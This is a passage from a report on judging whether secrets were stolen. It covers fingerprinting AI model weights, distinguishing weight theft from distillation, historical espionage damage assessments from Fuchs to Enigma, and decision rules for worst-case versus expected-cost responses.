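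If the model doesn't give the planted response, that is much weaker evidence, because the thief may have removed the fingerprint. Yoon and colleagues consider planted fingerprints fragile under long further training, though they were promoting an alternative. The owner also has to keep the string secret, and publishing the proof would reveal it. Planting several strings would let the owner show one to a court and keep the others for later cases.

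### Telling theft from distillation

If a rival's new model answers questions much like the owner's, down to the same recurring phrases, the rival might be running stolen weights. It might instead have distilled the owner's model, using answers that it collected through ordinary customer accounts or that other people posted on web pages. Or the two companies might have trained on much the same public text. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

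Even technical similarities can have an innocent cause. *TokenPrint* (2026), which describes a fingerprint based on models' tokens, found that sharing a tokenizer raised the similarity between two models but did not fully explain it. An Alibaba model and its own chat version scored 0.76, while the same model and a chat version of Llama scored 0.20.

Distillation has become a particularly important alternative explanation to weight theft. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They said the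 companies reached the models through proxies, resellers and shared subscriptions, in breach of the developers' terms of use.

This is an accusation of querying models without permission, and the agencies' summary does not mention stolen weights. Other accounts can obscure the difference. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) used the word "steal" for similar American accusations that April. Just Security wrote that people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek had been seen in 2024 "exfiltrating large volumes of data" through OpenAI's interface. That data passed through a service OpenAI ran for its customers, so obtaining it did not require copying a file of weights.

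The advisory has at least one problem with its dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out in early 2025. The agencies may have combined the source models for later updates with those for the original models. The list is therefore unreliable evidence of which model contributed to which, though the mistake doesn't refute the wider accusation.

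China's commerce ministry replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), saying that the allegations had no factual or legal basis. It also called distillation common practice and said American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It did not address the specific models and dates in the advisory. The ministry had made the same two arguments earlier, after similar accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to the introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

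If the agencies are right, distillation would explain why a named company's model behaves like an American one, so the resemblance would be very weak evidence that the company had stolen weights. To show theft, the owner needs evidence that would be unlikely if the company had used only distillation.

| Evidence | Could distillation explain it? |
|---|---|
| Matching units in the two sets of weights | No. Zhu and colleagues' test treats a distilled model with its own random starting point as independent |
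| Correct completion of a secret string | Only if the string was in the answers the rival collected. The owner can search its query records for it |
| A trace of the owner's training order | Possibly. The owner's answers carry a faint trace, which a distilled model might pick up |
| A hidden pattern (watermark) in the text a model writes | Yes. A model can learn the pattern from watermarked answers |
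| Similar answers, style or abilities | Yes |

Distillation also tends to leave evidence in the owner's records, because somebody has to query the model. Millions of suspicious requests would make distillation more likely. Finding none is weaker evidence against it, because the rival may have spread its requests across many accounts or bought the answers from somebody else. A rival can both distill a model and steal its weights, so proof of distillation does not rule out theft.

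### When there is nothing to test

All these tests require the rival to release the model's weights, let the owner query it, or let some of its text become public. But a foreign intelligence service, for example, could run a stolen model only on its own computers to look for weaknesses in software, leaving the owner nothing to test. If only one thief in ten would release a model derived from the stolen one, testing every public model would catch at most 10 per cent of thefts.

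A thief could also use the stolen model to train a different one. Suppose a company privately uses stolen weights to generate billions of tokens of answers, trains a new model on those answers from a random starting point, and publishes the new model. The owner would find no match when comparing weights, because the new model was distilled from the stolen copy's answers and didn't start from its weights. The owner would find nothing in its query records either, because all the queries went to the stolen copy. The only evidence of the theft might then be in the owner's network records from when the weights were taken.

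## How earlier damage assessments compare with records opened later

Few damage assessments can be checked against evidence that could prove them wrong. For instance, the Chinese files that would settle the 1999 dispute remain closed. Some older cases allow a better check because a rival's archives opened, a codebreaking secret became public, or the FBI caught another spy. We can treat those assessments as forecasts of what the later records would contain.

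### The time that atomic spies saved

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on the British atomic bomb project and, from August 1944 to June 1946, at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, he confessed to passing secrets to Moscow. The staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy compiled the fullest public assessment of the damage, *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), for members of Congress.

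The staff named three people who had definitely passed atomic secrets: Fuchs, the British physicist Allan Nunn May, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos. They added Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in September 1950. The staff concluded that the four had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.

The staff based this number on the American project. They reasoned that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further along. The secrets would have saved the Soviet Union the same amount of time only if Soviet scientists faced the same obstacles.

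The British government gave no figure. When asked in June 1951, Prime Minister Clement Attlee said that ministers could only imagine what atomic knowledge the Soviet Union had, "because we cannot know" (Hansard, 1951). He added that a public statement might give secrets away.

The historian David Holloway wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) using Soviet documents and witnesses that became available from the late 1980s. These sources establish all four facts an assessor looks for: access, copying, possession and use. According to a Carnegie Corporation summary of the book (1995), Fuchs supplied key information about implosion, the method of detonating a plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb followed the American design. Yulii Khariton, the chief Soviet bomb designer, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, chose that design because they were under pressure to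 be quick. Holloway recounts this in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) and adds that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though "more slowly".

The time that espionage saved the Soviet program can still only be estimated. Holloway's book suggested that a bomb built without espionage would have been ready in 1951 or 1952, two or three years after the actual test. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) gave a figure of about two years, "according to some estimates". Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in September 1951, which fits these figures, although by then they had also learned from building the copy. The committee's minimum of 18 months is consistent with these later estimates.

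Its reasoning has held up less well. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviet Union did not know in August 1945 where it would get enough uranium. Kurchatov thought that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Later the first plutonium production reactor had to close for a year. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, about two years before the test that Americans found alarmingly early.

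These delays limit how much time a stolen design can save. Suppose plutonium will be ready in four years and designing a bomb without help takes five. A theft that cuts the design work to two years brings the bomb forward by only one year, because the designers still have to wait for plutonium.

The committee's staff also stressed that Fuchs had given the Soviets the theory behind gaseous diffusion, the process Oak Ridge used to enrich uranium. But Soviet engineers struggled with enrichment and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The fuel for the first Soviet bomb therefore did not come from this process, though the information may have been useful later.

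### The spies who were not on the list

The committee's list of spies was less accurate than its estimate of time. American codebreakers had already found another source at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall, in wartime Soviet intelligence telegrams they were decrypting in a programme later called Venona. The Armed Forces Security Agency reported in a secret memorandum of 22 August 1950 that Hall and his friend Savile Sax had supplied information directly to Soviet officers, outside Fuchs's network (AFSA, 1950). The FBI could not arrest them because nothing except the decrypts incriminated them.

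The committee published its study eight months later without mentioning Hall. Its staff may not have known about him, or they may have had to leave him out because they used only publishable information. A reader of the public study would have thought the list of proven spies was complete, but a few officials knew it was not. The government did not release the decrypts until 1995.

Hall's absence distorted the committee's view of the others. Its staff thought Greenglass had been useful mainly for corroborating Fuchs, and ranked him the least damaging of the four because he had no scientific training. Hall, a physicist, was a much better check on Fuchs's reports.

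The staff could not have known how much corroboration mattered. In October 1941 John Cairncross, a British official whom the committee also did not list, gave Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, seems to have suspected a trap because the information was too good. With the German army approaching Moscow, the government did nothing with the report. Stalin ordered a research project only in September 1942, after information had arrived by another route. An assessor can therefore be wrong to treat a second spy's copy of the same secret as worthless, because it may be why the adversary believes the first.

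More names came out after the Cold War. Melita Norwood's spying in Britain became public in the 1990s, though Pruitt notes that its effect on the Soviet programme is unclear. Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist and former KGB officer, copied passages from Soviet intelligence files by hand in the mid-1990s. His notebooks, published in 2009, identify Russell McNutt, an engineer on the Oak Ridge project, as a recruit of Julius Rosenberg, Greenglass's brother-in-law. The committee's staff had written that none of the Rosenbergs' spying bore directly on atomic energy except through Greenglass.

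By contrast, the assessors probably overestimated Pontecorvo's importance. They ranked him second to Fuchs, although they did not know whether he had spied before he fled, because Moscow now had everything he remembered and the consequences were the same either way. That reasoning made sense for planning, but it could not explain the Soviet bomb, which was tested a year before he arrived. Some former Soviet intelligence officers later claimed that he had been an important agent, but no published document has settled whether he was.

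### What Fuchs gave away about the hydrogen bomb

Hans Bethe, who had led the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos during the war, made a narrower assessment in a secret memorandum of May 1952. Fuchs had attended a 1946 conference on the "classical Super", a proposed hydrogen bomb in which an atomic explosion would ignite a cylinder of liquid deuterium (heavy hydrogen). By the end of 1950, calculations had shown that the deuterium would be extremely hard to ignite and the reaction would probably die out. Bethe concluded that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure". Hirsch and Mathews (1990) obtained part of the memorandum and published this passage in *The H-Bomb*.

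Soviet records largely support Bethe on the design. Fuchs passed on information about the Super in 1948. Soviet leaders set up two groups to investigate a hydrogen bomb, and only one of them saw his material. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group, thought of the layered bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953.

But a faulty design can still prompt a rival to start work, as it did here. The effect was limited because Beria did not act on the scientists' recommendation until President Truman announced an American hydrogen bomb programme in early 1950. Fuchs also knew about designs other than the Super. Bernstein (2010) describes one from 1946, by Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann, that could have changed both countries' programmes, although neither used it.

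Bethe was more mistaken about what the Soviet Union would do without help. The successful American design used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a separate charge of fusion fuel. American scientists had arrived at it partly by accident, so Bethe thought it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if Soviet scientists had taken a similar course. Soviet scientists tested their own version in November 1955.

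Hirsch and Mathews proposed an explanation that did not depend on the coincidence. They suggested that fallout from the first American hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, could have revealed that the fuel had been compressed. Bethe agreed that the debris could "definitely" have helped. The theory was plausible, and British scientists had learned the principle from Soviet fallout.

Documents released later suggest that Soviet scientists did not learn the principle behind their 1955 bomb from American fallout. Soviet officials were not sure that the 1952 American explosion had been thermonuclear. Just before the 1955 test, Kurchatov, Khariton and two senior officials wrote to the party leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of the same principle, though the size of American explosions suggested they had. They are unlikely to have written this if they had found the principle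 in the fallout. Holloway takes the letter as evidence that the Soviet scientists discovered it independently.

### The Pueblo and John Walker

North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, a US Navy ship that intercepted radio and radar signals, on 23 January 1968 and held the crew for 11 months. After their release, the NSA questioned them and wrote its final review, *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment USS Pueblo*. The review considers separately what North Korea had learned about American eavesdropping and about American ciphers.

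The damage to eavesdropping was severe, and the assessors called the loss unprecedented in the history of American signals intelligence. The crew had spent 20 to 40 minutes trying to destroy documents and equipment in great confusion, and threw only one weighted bag of papers overboard. The assessors estimated that North Korea held between 50 and 80 per cent of the classified documents, a wide range because they did not know how much torn paper the North Koreans could piece together. The crew had made only about 5 per cent of the interception equipment unusable.

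The assessors were much less worried about ciphers. They accepted that North Korea now understood the principles of all four types of cipher machine aboard. Such machines are meant to stay secure even if an enemy has one, as long as the enemy lacks the key, a secret setting that users change regularly. The NSA thought it possible but unlikely that an enemy would obtain or work out the keys, so it rated the threat from losing the machines as "zero to minimal".

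The crew could not say which of the ship's keys they had destroyed, so the assessors presumed that North Korea might have captured them all. On 24 January, the day after the ship's capture, users of the main systems received orders to stop using the current keys, and the Navy replaced the keys for later months.

The assessors corrected one reassuring mistake that officials had made. In January 1968, officials presumed that the crew had already destroyed the keys for November and December 1967, as Navy rules required, so they did not order a full review of the messages those keys protected. But the keys were still aboard. The list authorising their destruction had never reached the ship because the Post Office had returned it. Investigators discovered the mistake only when the crew came home.

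Nobody at the NSA knew that John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, had gone to the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967 and offered to sell keys. He and the people he recruited supplied keys, including some for types of machine that the Pueblo had carried, until the FBI arrested him in May 1985. The Soviets had therefore begun obtaining keys, which the NSA considered unlikely, before North Korea captured the ship.

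The NSA's reasoning about the machines was sound, but the "zero to minimal" rating depended on the keys being safe. The assessors had warned that captured manuals on how the Navy distributed keys would help Communist governments try to obtain them. The rating would have been more useful if the assessors had stated that the damage was minimal provided nobody was selling the keys, and had noted how the Navy would find out if somebody were. The EP-3 team's assessment in 2001 depended on the same condition.

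Even after Walker's arrest, the extent of the harm from the Pueblo's capture remains unclear. The NSA had no firm evidence that North Korea had shared the papers captured from the ship with the Soviet Union, though it thought this likely. Walker also sold technical manuals, so Soviet engineers might not have needed the ship's machines. The Soviet files that could show how much each source contributed are not public.

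### The German inquiries into Enigma

German officials had more warnings about Enigma, their main military cipher machine, than American officials had about Walker. Germany still kept Enigma in service throughout the Second World War, while Britain and later the United States read much of the traffic it encrypted.

The earliest warning, which was also among the best, came in 1939. *Der Fall WICHER*, an internal NSA study by Meyer, describes how the German army found decrypted German messages after conquering Poland that year. Captured Polish staff confirmed that their colleagues had broken Enigma, but they could not explain how, and the young mathematicians who knew the method had escaped.

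German analysts then looked for a weakness themselves and found that enciphering the starting position for each message twice, as operators did, could sometimes reveal the key. Exploiting this would take a special machine or a long run on punched-card equipment, and the analysts doubted that the Poles had made that effort. They changed the procedure in 1940, made another setting more complicated, and stopped worrying. The changes helped, but the analysts wrongly assumed that an enemy would need the same weakness again.

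In September 1941 Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, asked whether the enemy might be reading his orders, because convoys were avoiding his patrol lines. The naval staff told him that a penetration of the Enigma cipher "does not come into question", according to the Naval Submarine League, an American association. The staff also began a full investigation. Later that month a British submarine appeared at a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands where U-boats were meeting. The investigators again concluded that the cipher was secure.

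The evidence became stronger in August 1943, when a German agent in Washington reported that the Allies were currently reading orders to U-boats. The navy also noticed that Allied forces had appeared at every U-boat rendezvous early that month. Naval officials considered whether the Allies had broken the cipher but preferred to blame radar and treason.

Those explanations were plausible. Radar did help the Allies find submarines, and Allied aircraft usually "sighted" a target before an attack so that the Germans would have another explanation for it. But the navy apparently never learned about the decrypts found in Poland, and the armed forces high command never learned about the agent's warning, so nobody compared the two.

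Accounts differ on how confident the Germans were in Enigma. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of a book by the historian Rebecca Ratcliff, reports that the wartime code makers did not accept that Enigma had been broken until Britain announced it in 1974. Meyer thinks they suspected more than they admitted. In late 1942 the air force's chief signal officer called Enigma only 50 per cent secure and banned sending operational orders by radio. In 1944 a young naval lieutenant showed that a codebreaker could recover the key by correctly guessing 50 letters of a message. The navy decorated him and ordered new rotors, but the order came too late to make a difference.

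Meyer argues persuasively that many Germans were suspicious. But most of them suspected traitors or captured keys, so they issued extra code words and gave U-boats individual settings. These measures made the Allied codebreakers' work harder but didn't stop it. The Germans never lost confidence in their cipher teleprinter, whose messages the Allies were also reading.

### The record

| Assessment | What the assessors concluded | What later evidence shows | Direction of error |
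|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, time saved | At least 18 months | Most estimates are around two years | None apparent |
| The same study, the spies | Three proven, plus Pontecorvo | Several more, including Hall and Cairncross | Too few |
| The same study, Pontecorvo | Second most damaging | No published document proves that he spied before he fled | Probably too alarming |
| Bethe, Fuchs's information on the Super | It would lead to failure | Sakharov's group succeeded without it, but it prompted Soviet work | Slightly too reassuring |
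| Bethe, the Soviet path to a hydrogen bomb | Finding the American design would be a remarkable coincidence | Soviet scientists found its equivalent, apparently without a leak | Too reassuring about Soviet ability |
| NSA, the Pueblo's cipher machines | "Zero to minimal" threat | Walker was already selling keys | Too reassuring |
| German inquiries, Enigma | No lasting break; radar or treason explained the losses | The Allies read much of the traffic | Much too reassuring |

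In the largest errors in the table, the assessors understated what a rival knew or could do. They were most likely to exaggerate when they already had a suspect, because they could presume he had revealed everything he knew.

### Why assessors made the same mistakes

The German navy repeatedly judged its losses one at a time. Suppose its investigators put the chance of a broken cipher at 2 per cent, and that a suspicious sinking is twice as likely if the cipher is broken as if it is secure. One sinking raises the chance only to about 4 per cent, which an investigator could reasonably dismiss. Ten independent sinkings would raise it to about 95 per cent. But if each inquiry starts again from 2 per cent, each will end at about 4 per cent, however many sinkings there have been.

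Better Allied radar could explain many of the sinkings at once, so they were not fully independent evidence of a compromise. The useful cases were those that radar explained poorly, such as the meeting in a remote bay. The navy could also have tested Enigma by using it to announce a false rendezvous and watching whether Allied forces came.

The Pueblo assessors faced a different version of this problem, because a captured machine and a stolen key do little harm separately but together let an enemy read messages. An assessor who knows of one loss should look for the other before calling the damage minimal.

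Officials also preferred explanations that did not fault their own systems. They could respond to treason by changing keys and investigating clerks, but a broken machine meant replacing equipment across the armed forces in the middle of a war. Some of the people assessing the evidence also had a personal stake. Wilhelm Fenner, a senior cryptographer who had helped to develop Enigma's plugboard, was unwilling even after the war to say that the Poles had broken the machine. An outside reviewer might have been more willing to accept the captured decrypts.

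Another mistake was judging a rival by one's own experience. The Poles and the British built the special machinery that German analysts had thought would be too much trouble. Bethe and the committee's staff both judged Soviet progress by the American programme, and the staff's estimate was about right, probably by luck.

Assessors can also attribute one spy's leaks to another spy who is already known. In February 1947 *The New York Times* reported that Bernard Baruch, who had led the American delegation to talks on atomic control, believed that the Soviet Union had obtained atomic secrets. Soviet delegates had used phrases and asked questions that seemed to depend on classified information. Baruch was right about the leak, but some members of Congress connected it with the spy ring that Canada had recently broken up, to which May had belonged. Fuchs, who had also given atomic secrets to the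 Soviet Union, remained free for three more years.

### How far later records can settle the matter

Opened archives are incomplete too. The Venona decrypts cover only some of the telegrams, and AFSA noted that Morton Sobell, an active member of the Rosenberg ring, did not appear in them. Absence from the decrypts therefore doesn't clear anyone. AFSA's memorandum also wrongly described Greenglass as an atomic scientist and the husband of Julius Rosenberg's sister, when he was a machinist and the brother of Rosenberg's wife.

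The Soviet records reached historians through more intermediaries. Russian intelligence officials chose which files to show Vassiliev, and other historians cannot compare his notes with the originals. Soviet physicists and intelligence veterans have argued since the 1990s over who deserved credit for the bomb. Many of the physicists had not known that their project used stolen information. Kurchatov had hidden the source, and colleagues admired what they took to be his scientific intuition.

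Bernstein writes that the Russians have freely acknowledged receiving the atomic bomb from Fuchs but insist that nobody gave them the hydrogen bomb. The acknowledgement is strong evidence because it somewhat reduces the credit they can claim. The denial protects their reputation, so the internal letter of 1955 is better evidence than the denial itself that nobody gave them the hydrogen bomb.

German testimony has a similar problem. Senior cryptographers told Allied interrogators that Enigma was unbreakable, and used that claim to excuse their own failure to break Typex, a British machine built on similar lines. A captured army war diary and the statements of junior staff show less confidence in Enigma. Meyer rightly gives these sources more weight, although most of the army codebreakers' records disappeared before Allied teams could find them.

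Archives sometimes settle only part of what happened. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Stalin showed so little interest that the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, thought he had not understood its importance. Soviet documents show that Stalin had known about the American project for years, but they do not show what he replied. Truman remembered him hoping that America would use the weapon against Japan, the British Foreign Secretary remembered him saying "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod.

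Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases either, since they are well known partly because somebody was badly wrong. When investigators correctly conclude that nothing was stolen, there is usually no scandal and no later discovery to confirm it. A wrong conclusion may never come out, as it would not have in Walker's case if the FBI had failed to catch him.

This comparison is not yet possible for Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the names of American agents to Moscow from 1985 to 1994, because the full CIA damage assessment is still secret and Russia has not opened its files on him.

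## Choosing between worst-case and probability-weighted assumptions

Officials may have good reason to act as if a theft happened even when it probably didn't. If replacing a codebook costs little and continuing to use a stolen one could lose a battle, even a small chance of theft justifies replacing it. An assessor therefore has to judge how likely the theft was separately from how the owner should respond to the possibility.

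Assessors often merge worst-case and probability-weighted assumptions. The Pentagon's Snowden review assumed that he had taken everything he accessed, which was a cautious basis for planning repairs, but other people repeated the assumption as a finding. The opposite mistake is to let the difficulty of a response affect the judgement about what happened. German officials may have done this with Enigma, which would have been very hard to replace.

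### Likelihood and confidence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, helps to keep the questions separate. It forbids analysts to let policy preferences influence their judgements and gives them a fixed vocabulary for likelihood, with two equivalent terms for each range of probability.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
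|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5 per cent |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20 per cent |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45 per cent |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55 per cent |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80 per cent |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95 per cent |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99 per cent |

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support that judgement. Analysts are not allowed to state both in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University found that sentences combining them had confused senior readers.

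The shipyard's security team could write: "It is unlikely that the intruder copied the propeller design. We have low confidence in this judgement because the server kept no record of which files anyone opened." If the team instead wrote that it had "low confidence that the intruder copied the design", some readers would think copying was improbable, and others would think the evidence was poor.

Confidence matters to a decision because it indicates how far new evidence might move the likelihood. Suppose the shipyard would change its design if the probability of theft were above 30 per cent, and the team puts it at 25 per cent. A few more days of searching could easily change the decision if the team has low confidence in its estimate, but would probably be a waste of time if it has high confidence.

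The vocabulary is too coarse for some decisions. "Unlikely" covers 20 to 45 per cent, so the shipyard can't tell from the word whether the probability is above 30 per cent. Assessors who know the threshold for a decision should say which side of it they think the probability is on. The scale also has no terms for anything below 1 per cent, although the difference between one chance in 200 and one in 20,000 can matter a great deal when the loss would be catastrophic.

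Several other rules in the directive apply to worst-case assumptions. Analysts must state an assumption explicitly when it fills an important gap in the information, and explain what would change if it were wrong. They also may not avoid a difficult judgement to reduce the risk of being wrong. An agency that assumes an intruder took everything avoids the risk of missing a theft, but does not say how likely the theft was. The official grade "compromise cannot be ruled out" has the same problem, since it could apply to a 2 per cent chance of theft or a 90 per cent one.

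### Three decision rules

Suppose a defence ministry suspects that a spy copied the plans of its air-defence network. If the spy did copy them and the ministry does nothing, the theft will cost it $400 million. Rearranging the network would cost $150 million and halve the loss from a theft.

| Choice | Cost if there was a theft | Cost if there was no theft | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange the network | 150 + 200 = 350 | 150 | 150 |
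| Leave it alone | 400 | 0 | 50 |

The maximin rule compares only the worst result of each choice and picks the least bad. Rearranging the network costs at most 350 and leaving it alone could cost 400, so under this rule the ministry should rearrange it.

The regret rule, or minimax regret, compares each choice with the best one the ministry could have made if it had known the truth. If there was a theft, leaving the network alone is worse than rearranging it by 50. If there was no theft, rearranging it is worse by 150. Under this rule, the ministry should leave the network alone, because its largest possible regret would be 50 rather than 150. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, though the two lead to the same choice only in special cases.

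The expected-cost rule weights each result by its probability, *p*. Rearranging the network costs 150 + 200*p* on average, and leaving it alone costs 400*p*. Rearranging is cheaper only if *p* is above 75 per cent.

The answers change if rearranging the network costs only 20. The worst case is then 220 with the change and 400 without it. The largest regret is 20 with the change and 180 without it. Both rules favour the change. The expected-cost rule also favours it if the probability of theft is above 10 per cent, in which case the ministry doesn't need to choose between the three rules.

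In general, a measure that costs *C* and would save *S* if there were a theft is justified under the expected-cost rule when *p* is above *C*/*S*. Under the worst-case rule, it is justified when *C* is less than *S*, which is equivalent to using the expected-cost rule with *p* = 1. Under the regret rule, *C* must be less than half of *S*, which is equivalent to setting *p* = 0.5. So in a choice like this one, with two options and two possible states of the world, officials who say they have no probability and use the worst-case rule are acting as if the probability were 100 per cent.

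The regret rule gives a different answer if the ministry can do part of the work. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that, when the better choice is unknown, the rule then always favours doing only part of the work. In the first example, if costs and savings both rise in proportion to the work done, the ministry should rearrange a quarter of the network. Its regret would be 37.5 whether or not there had been a theft.

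Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change which of the other options the regret rule recommends, an odd weakness that *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes as very widespread. Suppose the ministry could also replace the entire network for 240 and avoid any loss from the theft. The largest regret is now 160 for leaving the network alone, 150 for rearranging it and 240 for replacing it. Adding replacement has therefore changed the recommendation from leaving the network alone to rearranging it. Yet there is no probability of theft at which rearranging has the lowest expected cost. Below 60 per cent the ministry should leave the network alone, and above 60 per cent it should replace it.

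Examples like this are a good reason to prefer expected cost when the assessor can give even a rough probability. The statistician Leonard Savage provided a theoretical reason in 1954, when he showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain reasonable-looking conditions must act as though they assigned probabilities to events and maximised an expected value. But his result doesn't supply the probabilities, and a cautious official can still give extra weight to severe losses.

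### Why officials replace cipher keys on suspicion

The ratio *C*/*S* explains why officials react so differently to similar suspicions. Suppose a new set of cipher keys costs 1 and would save 100 if an enemy had the old set. Replacing the keys is worthwhile if the probability of theft is above 1 per cent, and few suspicions are weaker than that. The new keys can't protect messages the enemy has already recorded, but that loss is the same whatever officials decide, so it doesn't affect the choice.

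Withdrawing a network of agents does much more damage. It might lose intelligence valued at 300 and prevent harm valued at 400 if the adversary had the agents' names, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that the adversary has them is above 75 per cent. This threshold would be lower for an agency that valued the agents' lives more, so two officials who agree about the evidence can reasonably disagree about what to do.

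A stolen weapon design can be an even harder case, because replacing the weapon takes years and the rival keeps whatever it has learned. If a new design would cost 500 and save only 100, the right choice under all three rules is to keep the old one, even if the theft is certain. Keeping the weapon in service is therefore not evidence that officials think the design is safe.

Officials can apply the same test to each part of a response. An agency that can't justify withdrawing a whole network might still move the two agents most likely to be on the stolen list, or stop giving new secrets to an office under suspicion.

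There is also less reason to wait for an investigation when protective measures are cheap. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a spy copied the air-defence plans, and an investigation could settle the matter. A theft would cause a loss of 400, or 200 if the ministry rearranges the network. If rearranging it costs 150, the ministry's best choice without an investigation is to leave the network alone, at an expected cost of 200. With an investigation, it would rearrange the network only if there had been a theft, at a total cost of 350, or 175 on average. The investigation is therefore worth up to 25. If rearranging the network costs only 20, the expected cost is 120 without an investigation and 110 with one, so the investigation is worth at most 10. If the loss grows by more than the investigation is worth while investigators work, as it usually does with keys in daily use, the ministry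 should act first.

### Arguments for assuming the worst

One argument for worst-case assumptions is that adversaries hide their thefts, as the Soviet Union did for years in the Walker case. Concealment makes a lack of evidence less reassuring, but it doesn't make theft certain.

A stronger argument is that some losses can't be repaired. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out three conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought the worst-case rule plausible:

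1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
2. The chooser cares very little about what could be gained by taking the risk.
3. The risky choice could end in a result that the chooser could hardly accept.

Replacing a cipher key can meet all three conditions, because there is almost nothing to gain by keeping the old key. Withdrawing agents doesn't meet the second condition, because the intelligence they would continue to supply may be very valuable.

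Sunstein also describes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the probabilities, most people would take the second option. Gardiner adds that the worst case has to be realistic. Without that requirement, someone assessing damage could justify any expense by imagining a more capable spy.

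The expected-cost rule can also allow for severe harm. If a theft of the air-defence plans would cost 40,000 instead of 400, and rearranging the network still cost 150 and halved the loss, the threshold would fall from 75 per cent to 0.75 per cent. The ministry would act on a slight suspicion without assuming that the theft had happened. The rule works less well when nobody can put a meaningful number on the loss, as with a defeat from which a country might never recover.

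The third argument is that the probabilities are too unreliable to use. In what economists call "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight, people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. Sunstein quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who wrote that a political scientist could be made to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, but that nobody would consider acting on the number. According to Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), decision science has no consensus method for uncertain catastrophes. Sunstein also rejects treating every outcome as equally likely, which he considers arbitrary. The regret rule has the same problem in the two-option example, where it amounts to assuming even odds.

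Most suspected thefts are less uncertain than the future of Norway. Investigators have some logs, some witnesses and a record of similar cases, so they can often give a range for the probability of theft. If that range is 20 to 60 per cent, the ministry should rearrange its network when doing so costs 20 and leave it alone when doing so costs 150, wherever in the range the true probability lies. The exact probability matters only when the threshold for acting falls inside the range. An official then has to judge how much caution is worth, and the worst-case rule is a reasonable choice if Rawls's other two conditions hold.

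### What worst-case assumptions cost

Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case can impose high costs and risks, give up large benefits, or create new risks that nobody can estimate. An intelligence agency that withdraws its agents may fail to see a war coming, which could be worse than losing the agents. Replacing a tested cipher system in a hurry can introduce faults that the old one didn't have. A worst-case analysis also has to include the worst results of the response, and may then no longer support acting.

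The cost of responding to false alarms also adds up. Suppose the ministry investigates 100 suspicions, each with a 10 per cent chance of being a real theft that would cost 400. If it spends 150 on every one to halve the loss, it will pay about 17,000 in total, including 15,000 for the measures and 2,000 for the remaining losses from ten thefts. If it does nothing, it will pay about 4,000. The worst-case rule can still be defended when a single loss could be one the country would not survive, because a lower average cost would not help it then, but most compromises don't carry that risk.

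People may also ignore probability without meaning to. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) cites experiments involving electric shocks and arsenic as evidence that when a risk provokes strong emotion, people's concern changes little even if the probability of harm changes greatly. A vivid account of what an enemy could do with a secret might therefore affect officials almost as much when the theft is very unlikely as when it is nearly certain.

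Worst-case figures are politically useful to anyone who wants a bigger budget or a harsher punishment. An official who wants to play down a loss can misuse a probability just as easily, by choosing a low one. Others can at least check an upper bound against access records. The best protection against misuse is to publish both figures with the method behind each.

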